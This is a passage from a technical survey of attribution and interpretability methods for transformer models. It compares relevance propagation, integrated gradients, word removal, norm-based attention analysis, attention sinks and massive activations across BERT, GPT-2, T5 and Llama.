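The scores for GPT-2's final residual vector therefore add up to zero for every logit. In the earlier example with the final vector $(3,4)$ and a logit of 1.13, the two scores are −0.41 and 0.41. Holding the scale fixed gives scores of 0 and 1.13, which add up to the logit.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the version that includes the constant $\epsilon$. If $y$ is the normalised vector, then

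$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, about 0.001% of the total survives the step.

A calculation from the layer formulas shows that the consequences differ between the models. In GPT-2 and T5, the residual path carries part of the score past every normalisation except the last. BERT has no such bypass because each LayerNorm acts on the sum of the sublayer's input and output. At each token, these two parts always get equal and opposite scores.

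BERT also normalises the sum of its input embeddings, so every token's score on that sum is practically zero. The word embedding alone can have a nonzero score, but that score is the negative of the combined score for the position and segment embeddings. In GPT-2 and T5's encoder, rescaling a token's embedding doesn't change the input that the first attention block receives from that token. The token's score therefore omits whatever the token contributed through that block.

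### Relevance rules for normalisation and attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. In a linear layer with outputs $z_j=\sum_i x_iW_{ij}$, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

The shares add up to the score that came in, except for whatever the layer's biases absorb.

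Ali and colleagues extend this to LayerNorm by holding the divisor constant. Direct logit attribution does the same at the final normalisation, while LRP does it at every normalisation. The change takes one line of code per normalisation, which marks the divisor as constant before ordinary gradient times input is run.

The backward pass handles each LayerNorm separately, so the rule doesn't require the residual stream to be a plain sum and works for both BERT and GPT-2. Methods that follow the residual sum are harder to apply to BERT. One such method, ALTI-Logit, splits a logit among the input tokens by tracing it back through the residual connections. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to Llama but not to BERT, because post-norm and masked-word prediction would have required a substantial redesign.

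*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same treatment of normalisation in a different way. It replaces the division with a linear approximation at the zero vector, so relevance passes through unchanged. A linear approximation at the actual vector would assign nearly all the relevance to a constant term that belongs to no input.

The two methods differ more on attention. A head's output is a product of attention weights and values, and both depend on the words. Ali's method holds the weights constant, so relevance flows back only through the values, and nothing goes to the queries and keys that determined where the head looked. AttnLRP gives half to the values and half to the weights. It then sends the weights' half back through the softmax to the attention scores, and from there to the queries and keys. If $z_i$ is an attention score, $s_i$ the resulting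 weight and $R'_i$ the relevance of that weight, the rule is

$$R(z_i)=z_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_jR'_j\Big)$$

Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors makes the explanation depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $2\times3\times4=24$. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, the rule assigns 6 to each of them and 12 to the third. If it multiplies the last two first, the rule assigns 12 to the first number and 6 to each of the others.

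In BERT and GPT-2, the input vectors that LRP scores encode position as well as the token. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores no longer add up to the output if the relevance assigned to position is ignored.

### How well the rules work

Ali and colleagues tested their two changes separately on text classifiers that started from BERT's embeddings. They replaced a whole text with "UNK" tokens, then restored the words from most to least relevant while measuring the average probability of the correct class. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, restoring words in random order gave 0.664 and using gradient times input gave 0.847. Holding the attention weights constant raised this only to 0.855, while holding the LayerNorm scale constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. The LayerNorm change also helped more than the attention change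 on the other eight datasets, which included images and molecules.

Achtibat and colleagues compared more methods on larger models. For LLaMA 2, they replaced the most relevant tokens first in one run and the least relevant first in another, and measured the area between the two output curves. For the other two models, the table shows how often the highest-scoring token belonged to the correct answer in a passage:

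| Method | LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP did best throughout, but it led Ali's method by only three points on Flan-T5, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Achtibat's team attributes the much larger gap on Mixtral to that model's gated feed-forward blocks and the extra softmax used to choose between them.

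Arras and colleagues ran the same methods on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, which comes closest to a direct test across architectures. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and each method had to explain the difference between the two logits. The table gives the share of sentences in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
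|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| ALTI-Logit | Not adapted | 86.7% | 69.0% |

The same relevance method also ranked first in the larger model of each family. Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences. Whether a model is an encoder or a decoder doesn't account for them, since AttnLRP beats the simpler rules on BERT and Llama but not on GPT-2. The placement of normalisation doesn't either, since GPT-2 and Llama are both pre-norm. The random scores are lower for BERT because its tokenizer splits the same sentences into more tokens, so percentages can't be compared between columns.

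The size of the gradient did far better than gradient times input on BERT and GPT-2. This may be partly because normalisation removes only the part of the gradient that points along the input vector, and gradient times input depends entirely on that part. But neither method did well on Llama.

The benchmark is limited because it scores explanations on whether they point to the subject. A model might also use another word as a clue to the verb's number, and a faithful explanation would then score lower.

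### Relevance patching

LRP can also score internal components. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the coefficients from an LRP backward pass. Its rules hold the normalisation scale constant and treat GELU as multiplication by a fixed number, but leave attention unchanged. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

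They used 100 prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John, and measured the correlation of each method's scores with those from activation patching. Each cell gives the result for attribution patching, then for relevance patching:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
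| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

The gains are largest for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2. Attention outputs usually gained less, and in GPT-2 small they became slightly worse.

Baroni's experiment suggests that the normalisation rule is not responsible for the improvement, since removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 did not make attribution patching of the residual stream more accurate. Rezaei Jafari's team applied the rules for normalisation and GELU together, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. All eight models they tested are pre-norm decoders, so the test also doesn't show whether the result holds for BERT or T5.

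The team also searched Pythia-70M for the small set of features responsible for matching verbs to subjects. Relevance patching found sets about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each calculation.

### Integrated gradients from a zero baseline

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, often a vector of zeros, to the real input $x$:

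$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the change in output from the baseline to the input. Implementations approximate the integral with an average over a few points. Achtibat and colleagues used 20 points, which their formula places at $\alpha=0.05, 0.10,\dots,1$.

With a baseline of zero, the path does nothing but change the length of the input, and normalisation removes length. What this does to each model is again a calculation from the layer formulas, not an experimental result. In BERT, scaling the whole sum of word, position and segment embeddings gives the first layer

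$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\alpha x)=\gamma\odot\frac{\alpha(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Hugging Face's default for BERT is $\epsilon=10^{-12}$. If the summed embedding has a standard deviation of 0.05, the fraction reaches 99% of its full size at $\alpha=0.00014$. A 20-point average starts at $\alpha=0.05$, well after the change is over, so it gives every token a score near zero. This failure is easy to detect because the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

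Scaling only BERT's word embeddings avoids the problem, because the position and segment embeddings stay in place and the combined embedding changes direction, though unevenly. If the word embedding is four times as long as the sum of the other two and at right angles to it, the combined embedding turns by 76 degrees over the whole path, 45 of them in the first quarter.

A third option is to start the path after BERT's embedding LayerNorm. The first attention block then receives shorter vectors. At $\alpha=0.5$, its attention scores are a quarter of their usual size, ignoring biases, so its heads spread their attention more evenly. The next LayerNorm removes the overall change in length, so the attribution scores mainly reflect the flatter attention and the greater relative weight of the biases, which do not shrink.

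In GPT-2, if $a_1$ is the first attention block's output, the residual stream after that block is $\alpha x_0+a_1$. The block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so $a_1$ hardly changes until $\alpha$ is close to zero, while the embedding's direct contribution shrinks steadily. At small values of $\alpha$, the stream therefore contains little of the embedding itself but still contains the information the first block extracted from it. GPT-2's normalisation constant is larger, at $10^{-5}$, so $a_1$ changes less abruptly near zero. If the unscaled embedding has a standard deviation of 0.15, the block's normalised input is still at 92% of its full size at $\alpha=0.05$.

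The first attention block in T5's encoder behaves the same way. T5 also has no biases, so an encoder input of exactly zero produces an output of zero, and cross-attention adds nothing to the decoder. This makes zero a cleaner baseline for T5 than for BERT or GPT, but the output drops to zero suddenly at the very end of the path.

| What the path scales | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that enters the first layer | Almost no change until very near zero | First attention block unchanged, residual path fades | Same as GPT-2, in the encoder |
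| Word embedding only | Sum turns towards position and segment | Sum turns towards position, residual path fades | Same as the row above, since T5 adds no position vector |
| Output of the embedding LayerNorm | Attention flattens, biases gain weight | No such step | No such step |
| Final residual vector | Output head's dense layer responds | Almost no change until very near zero | Same as GPT-2, in the decoder |

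A report of integrated gradients therefore needs to state where the path starts as well as the baseline. In Achtibat's test, integrated gradients scored 10% on Flan-T5, far below the 60% for plain gradient times input. This might be because most of the path runs through states the model doesn't normally reach. But integrated gradients did better than gradient times input on Mixtral, which is also pre-norm with RMSNorm, so insensitivity to scale can't be the only cause.

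### Removing words

The simplest removal method, called occlusion or leave-one-out, takes out one word and records the change in output. LIME runs the model on many damaged copies of the text and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP averages the effect of adding a word over every possible selection $S$ of the other words. For word $i$ of $n$,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big]$$

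The calculation needs 1,024 versions of the ten-word sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". Kernel SHAP estimates the same scores by regression on a sample of those versions. The survey by Palikhe and colleagues lists adaptations of SHAP for BERT (TransSHAP) and T5 (TextGenSHAP).

Word-removal methods use only the model's output, so normalisation causes them no special difficulty. Their results depend on what replaces the removed word, and here the training objective matters.

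BERT was trained with mask tokens, but they replaced only about 12% of the tokens, whereas LIME and SHAP often remove half the text or more. A mask also prompts the model to infer the missing word. If the context makes "party" easy to guess, masking it changes little, and the word gets a low score even if the model relies on it. If BERT has been fine-tuned as a classifier, it may also have gone many training steps without a mask token in its input. The "UNK" token represents a word outside the vocabulary rather than a removed word.

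Each T5 placeholder stands for a span of any length, and the placeholders appear in numbered order. To stay close to this training format, a researcher who removes words has to replace each run of adjacent missing words with a single placeholder and renumber the placeholders in every altered copy of the input. The input then no longer shows how many words each run contained. A placeholder also prompts the decoder to write the missing text, so a model that should output "positive" may begin with a placeholder instead. The released T5 was trained both to fill in missing text and to perform tasks such as classification, but normally not in the same example.

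GPT-2 has no token for missing text. Deleting a word may make the sentence ungrammatical, and it moves every later word to a new position. Inserting "..." marks the gap, but people also write "..." to express hesitation or doubt, which could affect a sentiment classifier.

A decoder allows one kind of word removal that needs no replacement. Under a causal mask, the prediction at the fifth token is the one the model would make if the text ended there. *Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) applies the classifier's output layer at every position and scores each word by how much the prediction changes when that word is added. This takes a single run, but it would not work for BERT, which has no causal mask. The score also depends on word order, so "not" in "not good" is scored before the model has processed "good". In addition, the method relies on the output layer working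 at positions where it may never have been trained.

A second version combines these readings with Kernel SHAP and replaces the words it removes with "...". On SST-2 with GPT-2 medium, it scored 0.946 on the test that restores words in order of relevance, compared with 0.899 for Kernel SHAP given the same compute, 0.877 for integrated gradients and 0.826 for Ali's version of LRP. The test measures the model's output on partly masked text, so it favours methods that estimate their scores from such text.

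### Checking backward scores against removal

You and colleagues compared backward methods with leave-one-out in BERT-base. They removed each token through the attention mask, so that no other token could attend to it. This avoids choosing a replacement, but BERT normally meets such masking only for padding, not in the middle of a sentence. The table shows the average correlation with the leave-one-out scores:

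| Method | SST-2 sentences | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Here Ali's simpler treatment of attention did better than AttnLRP on short sentences and about as well on long reviews. Switching off relevance through the softmax one layer at a time improved the correlation most in the middle and later layers. The result for integrated gradients is consistent with BERT's first LayerNorm making the integration path useless. But integrated gradients also disagreed with leave-one-out (correlation −0.37) in a small image network with no softmax, so there must be other causes.

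Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. You's team also removed tokens cumulatively, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the difference in effect between the two orders. On IMDB the difference was 3.14 for the leave-one-out ranking, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for Ali's method. Long reviews repeat their verdict, so removing any single word may change little even when the words matter together.

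None of these studies changes the replacement while keeping the model fixed, so they can't show how much the replacement matters. The results for Ali's method suggest that the test conditions matter. With "UNK" tokens and BERT's embeddings, it scored 0.908 on SST-2 and 0.939 on IMDB, compared with 0.847 and 0.920 for gradient times input. In Kariyappa's tests on GPT-2, it scored 0.826 on SST-2 and 0.901 on IMDB, compared with 0.811 and 0.903. But the model also differed, and Kariyappa's team scored whole words on SST-2 and whole sentences on IMDB instead of tokens.

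## What attention weights leave out

Relevance rules for attention differ in how much relevance they assign to the attention weights. Many researchers skip the backward pass and use the weights themselves as the explanation. If a head at "party" gives "inviting" a weight of 0.4, the cell for that pair is dark in the attention map, and a reader concludes that "inviting" shaped the model's representation of "party". The weight is part of the computation, but what "inviting" adds to "party" also depends on the value vector for "inviting", the size of the existing residual stream, and the normalisation, which BERT and GPT-2 place differently.

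### The dispute over attention maps

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) gave reasons to trust attention maps. For each word, they treated the other word that a head attended to most as that head's prediction of a grammatically related word, and they tested all 144 heads in BERT-base this way. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always picking the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7%. No head did well across grammatical relations in general, and the best scored only 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for a trivial baseline. A match with grammar shows that the weights contain grammatical information, but not that the model used it to produce a particular output.

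In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace showed that recurrent text classifiers often gave nearly the same prediction under very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a model's own weights can still be informative when other weights would give a similar prediction. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines explanation.

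*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) lists several studies that removed the learned attention patterns of many transformer heads, or replaced them with uniform attention. Performance barely dropped, and in some cases it improved. The paper suggests that only a small part of a token's new vector may arrive through attention, a possibility that doesn't depend on how one defines "explanation".

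### Measuring vectors instead of weights

Their method, norm-based analysis, writes the output of a sublayer as a sum with one vector for each input token, then measures the length (norm) of each vector. For attention this takes only a rearrangement. If $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$, then apart from a constant bias the attention block's output is

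$$\mathrm{Attn}_i=\sum_j\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\,f^h(x_j),\qquad f^h(x)=\big(xW_V^h+b_V^h\big)W_O^h$$

where $W_O^h$ is the slice of $W_O$ that multiplies this head's output. An attention map displays $\alpha^h_{ij}$ and ignores $f^h(x_j)$. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.5, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4. Their contributions have lengths 0.4 and 0.8, so the token with a quarter of the weight contributes twice as much. To combine heads, the method adds their vectors before measuring, because two heads can write in opposite directions.

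The residual connection is easy to include because it adds $x_i$ only to position $i$. LayerNorm also splits exactly into one term for each vector in the sum, plus the constant bias $\beta$, if every term uses the divisor computed from the whole sum. Direct logit attribution splits LayerNorm in the same way.

In BERT, the vector at "party" after an attention block is therefore a sum of three things: a context part $c_i$, which arrives from the other tokens; an own part $p_i$, which comes from "party" through the residual connection and through attention to itself; and the constant $\beta$. The mixing ratio compares the first two:

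$$r_i=\frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert+\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

If the context part has length 3 and the own part has length 13, the ratio is 19%.

Vector length is a crude measure of influence because it treats all 768 dimensions alike. A short vector counts as a small contribution even if the next layer depends on its direction. The analysis also takes the attention weights as given, so it ignores how a token affects them. A mixing ratio of 19% measures only the size of the context's contribution, and the prediction may still depend heavily on it.

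### From 97% to 19% in BERT-base

Kobayashi's team ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens, through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a retrained version of BERT. About 12% of the tokens were masks, as in BERT's training. They computed the share due to context in five ways, each averaged over all tokens and layers:

| What the calculation counts | BERT-base, mean | BERT-base, range | RoBERTa-base, mean |
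|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 45.0–100% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 4.9–100% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the residual | 48.6% | 22.5–50.0% | 47.9% |
| Weights, value vectors and residual | 22.3% | 2.0–65.7% | 19.6% |
| The same plus LayerNorm | 18.8% | 1.3–61.3% | 16.2% |

The third row is the first row divided by two, because attention rollout, a popular way to combine attention maps from several layers, assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. The fourth row uses the actual vectors instead, and context's share falls to less than half of the figure in the third row. When the team drew the full result as a map, nearly all the dark cells were on the diagonal, which shows each token's contribution to itself.

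The attention block's output is so small partly because the value and output matrices tend to shrink their input. For random input, the combined transformation returns vectors 0.88 times as long in BERT-base and 0.80 times as long in BERT-large. Heads also often place their largest weights on tokens whose transformed vectors are short, so much of the attention weight adds very little to the output. LayerNorm then reduces attention's contribution slightly further, since its learned gains tend to be smaller in the dimensions that attention writes to.

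The result held on film reviews, news and sentence pairs, and across 25 retrained copies of BERT-base. But the ratio varied with model size. It was 15% in BERT-large and 37% in BERT-tiny, whose matrices lengthen vectors instead of shrinking them. The ratio was generally higher in early layers than in late ones, except for mask tokens, which had ratios of 19 to 30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15 to 20% overall. This fits the earlier finding that BERT mostly repeats ordinary words but has to infer masked ones from their neighbours.

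In BERT-base, common words took in more context than rare ones (a rank correlation of −0.54 between the ratio and a word's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word). The correlation was stronger in BERT-large but vanished or reversed in the four smaller models.

These results partly explain the puzzle about overwritten heads. If context supplies a fifth of the vector, changing how a head distributes its attention changes only part of that fifth. They also make the raw attention map weaker evidence for any claim about size. They are not evidence against Clark's syntactic heads, because a head can pick out the right verb and still write a short vector.

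### Feed-forward blocks in BERT and GPT-2

The 2021 study covered only post-norm encoders and stopped before the feed-forward block. That block works on each position separately, but it can still change how much each token contributes because the vector it receives is already a mixture. Its nonlinearity can strengthen the part that came from "inviting" and weaken the part that came from "week".

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extended the decomposition to this step. The difficulty is that $\phi(s_1+s_2)$ is not $\phi(s_1)+\phi(s_2)$. They applied integrated gradients from a zero baseline to each hidden unit. If the unit's input is $s=\sum_j s_j$, with one term per token, then token $j$ receives

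$$s_j\int_0^1\phi'(ts)\,dt=\frac{s_j}{s}\,\phi(s)$$

Each token's share of the unit's output is thus proportional to its share of the input. For GELU, this is the same as treating the activation function as multiplication by a fixed number, as relevance patching does. The problems with a zero baseline described in the previous section don't arise, because the path runs through one activation function and no normalisation.

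The team then built a token-by-token map before and after each component, and ranked all the cells of each map by size. Their measure of change is 1 minus the correlation between the two rankings, so zero means that the component left the order intact. The averages over layers were:

| Component | BERT-base | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Normalisation | 0.27 | 0.38 |

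Kobayashi and colleagues call these averages similar. The models differed more in where the changes happened. The feed-forward network had its largest effects in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT, but in the early layers of GPT-2. The residual connection also behaved differently across the models, and the team did not settle on a cause.

The two normalisation scores measure different things, because BERT's LayerNorm changes the stream itself, while GPT-2's changes only the copy passed to the feed-forward block. A score of 0.38 therefore does not mean that normalisation reshuffles GPT-2's stream more than BERT's. The scoring method may also raise GPT-2's score. Dividing the vector at one position by its standard deviation cannot change which token contributed most to that position, but it can change how cells from different positions rank against each other, and GPT-2's vectors differ greatly in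 length between positions.

BERT and GPT-2 both undo much of what their feed-forward networks do. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so the earlier mixture dominates when the two are added. The next LayerNorm also tends to have small gains in the few dimensions where that output is largest. Ignoring the 1% of dimensions with the smallest gains (about eight out of 768) reduced the network's effect on the map to 0.09 in BERT and almost to zero (0.02) in GPT-2. The links the network strengthens often make linguistic sense, such as those between the pieces of one word or the words of a fixed expression. How often two words occur together barely predicted which links were strengthened, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.14.

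These measurements allow a rough answer to an earlier question, how much of a token's embedding survives in a trained BERT. In the untrained example, where each sublayer's output was as long as its input, the embedding's coefficient fell to 0.0002. Suppose instead that context makes up 19% at each attention block, that each feed-forward output is half as long as the vector that bypasses it, that new and old parts are at right angles, and that the gains do nothing. The coefficient for the token's own part after twelve layers is then

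$$\left(\frac{0.81}{\sqrt{0.81^2+0.19^2}}\right)^{12}\times\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}}\right)^{12}\approx0.2$$

The assumptions are loose, and the token's own part includes what it adds to itself through attention. Still, the post-norm layout alone evidently does not erase the input. Trained sublayers add vectors small enough for most of the residual stream to remain after each layer normalization.

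### Following contributions through all the layers

An attention map for one layer relates "party" to the vectors that entered that layer. By layer 10, the vector at "inviting" is a mixture of the whole sentence, so an explanation in terms of input words has to trace contributions back through every layer. Three successors to norm-based analysis do this for encoders.

GlobEnc adds the second residual connection and second LayerNorm of each BERT layer to the measurement, then multiplies the layers' maps together, as rollout does. ALTI also combines layers by multiplication, but it measures each token's contribution by the distance between the token's vector and the full output, rather than by the vector's length. A long vector that points away from the output therefore no longer scores highly.

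Multiplying maps loses information because a map holds one positive number per pair of tokens and no direction, so two contributions that cancel in layer 5 still appear as two. DecompX instead carries one vector per input token through the whole network, including an approximation of the feed-forward nonlinearity, and then through the classifier. This gives each word a positive or negative score for a chosen class. DecompX is the only one of the three that explains a prediction rather than a representation. Kobayashi and colleagues note that refined maps of this kind, such as GlobEnc and DecompX, tend to give better attributions than gradient-based methods.

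### The separator token in BERT

Large weights on short vectors are common in BERT, and most of them fall on separator tokens. Every BERT input starts with a special token and has a separator token after each of its one or two texts. On 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens, Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. Uniform attention would give two tokens out of 128 only 1.6%. Heads in earlier layers attended heavily to the start token, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas.

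Clark's team proposed that the separator serves as a "no-op" for attention heads. Softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute at some position still has to put its attention somewhere. The head for direct objects suggests this role, since objects attend to their verbs while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. If the separator instead collected information about the whole segment for other heads to use, heads at its own position should attend broadly, but more than 90% of their attention went to the separators themselves.

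To test the idea, they measured how strongly BERT's training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the response to the separator's weight becomes very small. This is good evidence, with a qualification that follows from the attention formula. If $o_i$ is the head's output and $v_j$ the value vector at position $j$, then

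$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

A short value vector automatically makes this gradient small, so the gradient evidence and the norm-based evidence largely reflect the same fact. The gradient also measures the effect of raising one weight while all the others stay fixed, which is impossible under softmax.

### The first token in GPT-style models

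Decoders show the same pattern with the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, when they tried to run decoders on endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the last 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. In Llama-2-7B, the first token often received over half of the attention from a token 4,096 positions along, in every layer but the bottom two. Xiao's team attributes the first token's role to the causal mask, which makes it the only token that every position can attend to.

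The collapse is consistent with the no-op reading because softmax weights sum to 1, so the sink's share limits how much the other tokens contribute. Suppose the sink receives 80% of a head's attention and adds almost nothing to its output, while the other tokens share the remaining 20%. Without the sink, their weights rise to a total of 100%, and the head's output becomes about five times as large as the rest of the model was trained to handle.

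Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if, on average, more than 30% of the head's attention went to the first token. By this standard, 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL had a sink, as did 99% in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3, the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys were also much shorter, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough for a high score.

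The attention sink can depend on how a model encodes position. When the input was a single token repeated many times, the sink disappeared completely in Llama and Mistral but remained in 62% of heads in GPT-2 XL. Llama adds no position vector to the residual stream, so identical tokens produce identical vectors at every position, including the first. GPT-2 adds learned position vectors, which keep the first position distinct.

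Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to specific weights. An attention score contains the term

$$b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K)$$

where $b_Q$ is the bias that GPT-2 adds to every query. This term depends on the token being looked at and not on the token that is looking, so it raises or lowers the score of position $j$ for everyone. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the first position vector into a signal with a few very large entries, and the key matrices of later layers map those entries onto the query bias. The team tested each link on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, and measured the average attention that later tokens paid to the first token in layers 4 to 11:

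| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Use the second position vector at the first position | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
| Set the first word's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest entries | 0.367 |
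| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, the sink therefore forms at the first position regardless of which word is there, but in some newer decoders it depends partly on a specific token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) moved the special start token of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B further into the text, and the sink moved with it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) links this to training. A model trained with a start token always in first place loses its sink when that token is missing, while a model trained without one forms a sink at whatever token comes first. Anyone comparing attention maps across decoders needs to know whether the tokenizer added a start token.

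GPT-2's circuit can't be universal, as Ran-Milo and colleagues point out, because models that lack any one of its parts still have sinks.

### Massive activations

The few very large entries in GPT-2's first-position signal are an example of massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition, under which a model has them if the largest value in its residual stream exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2 and argues that they act as hidden bias terms in attention. Massive activations usually occur at the same tokens as attention sinks, which raises the question of whether one causes the other.

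Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the connection in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, typically feed-forward blocks, add enormous values to a few dimensions at the first token. A pre-norm residual stream is a plain sum, so the values stay until a block near the end adds their negatives. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 sublayers, they appear at sublayer 4 and disappear at sublayer 62. The first token is affected so reliably partly because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same matrix to it in every text.

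Normalisation then turns a vector with huge values into one that barely changes between texts. If one entry in a vector of 768 numbers is 3,000 and the rest are about 1, the root mean square is about 108, so RMSNorm reduces the large entry to 27.7 and the others to about 0.01. Almost nothing of the original token remains in the normalised copy used by attention. The keys computed from that copy are also nearly constant, and a head can learn to direct its queries at them when it has no useful information to move.

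Sun's team then trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each, and changed one part at a time:

| Model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sublayer outputs normalised too | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Outputs normalised; on the input side, only queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
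| Normalisation replaced by a squashing function on each number | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Heads of size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The changes in the second, third and fourth rows remove most of the massive activations but leave the sinks. The change in the last row leaves far fewer sinks and makes the activations ten times as large. Neither phenomenon therefore requires the other, and Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary pre-norm makes them coincide. The earlier GPT-2 experiment is consistent with this, since removing LayerNorm shortened the first token's vector far more than it reduced the share of heads with sinks. The gated models also support the no-op reading, because a head that can switch itself off directly has little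 need for a sink, and their perplexity is no worse.

None of these models uses BERT's post-norm, so the study does not test BERT's layout directly. However, BERT's layer normalization divides 768 numbers by their own standard deviation, which leaves no entry larger than about 27.7. BERT's stream could therefore hold values in the thousands only if the learned gains or biases were enormous. BERT still has a strong sink at the separator, which Xiao and colleagues confirmed in most layers. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) also found milder outlier dimensions in every layer of BERT-base and traced them to the position vectors, where only the vector for the first position has such values. These differ from massive activations, which affect only a few tokens.

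### Whether a sink does anything

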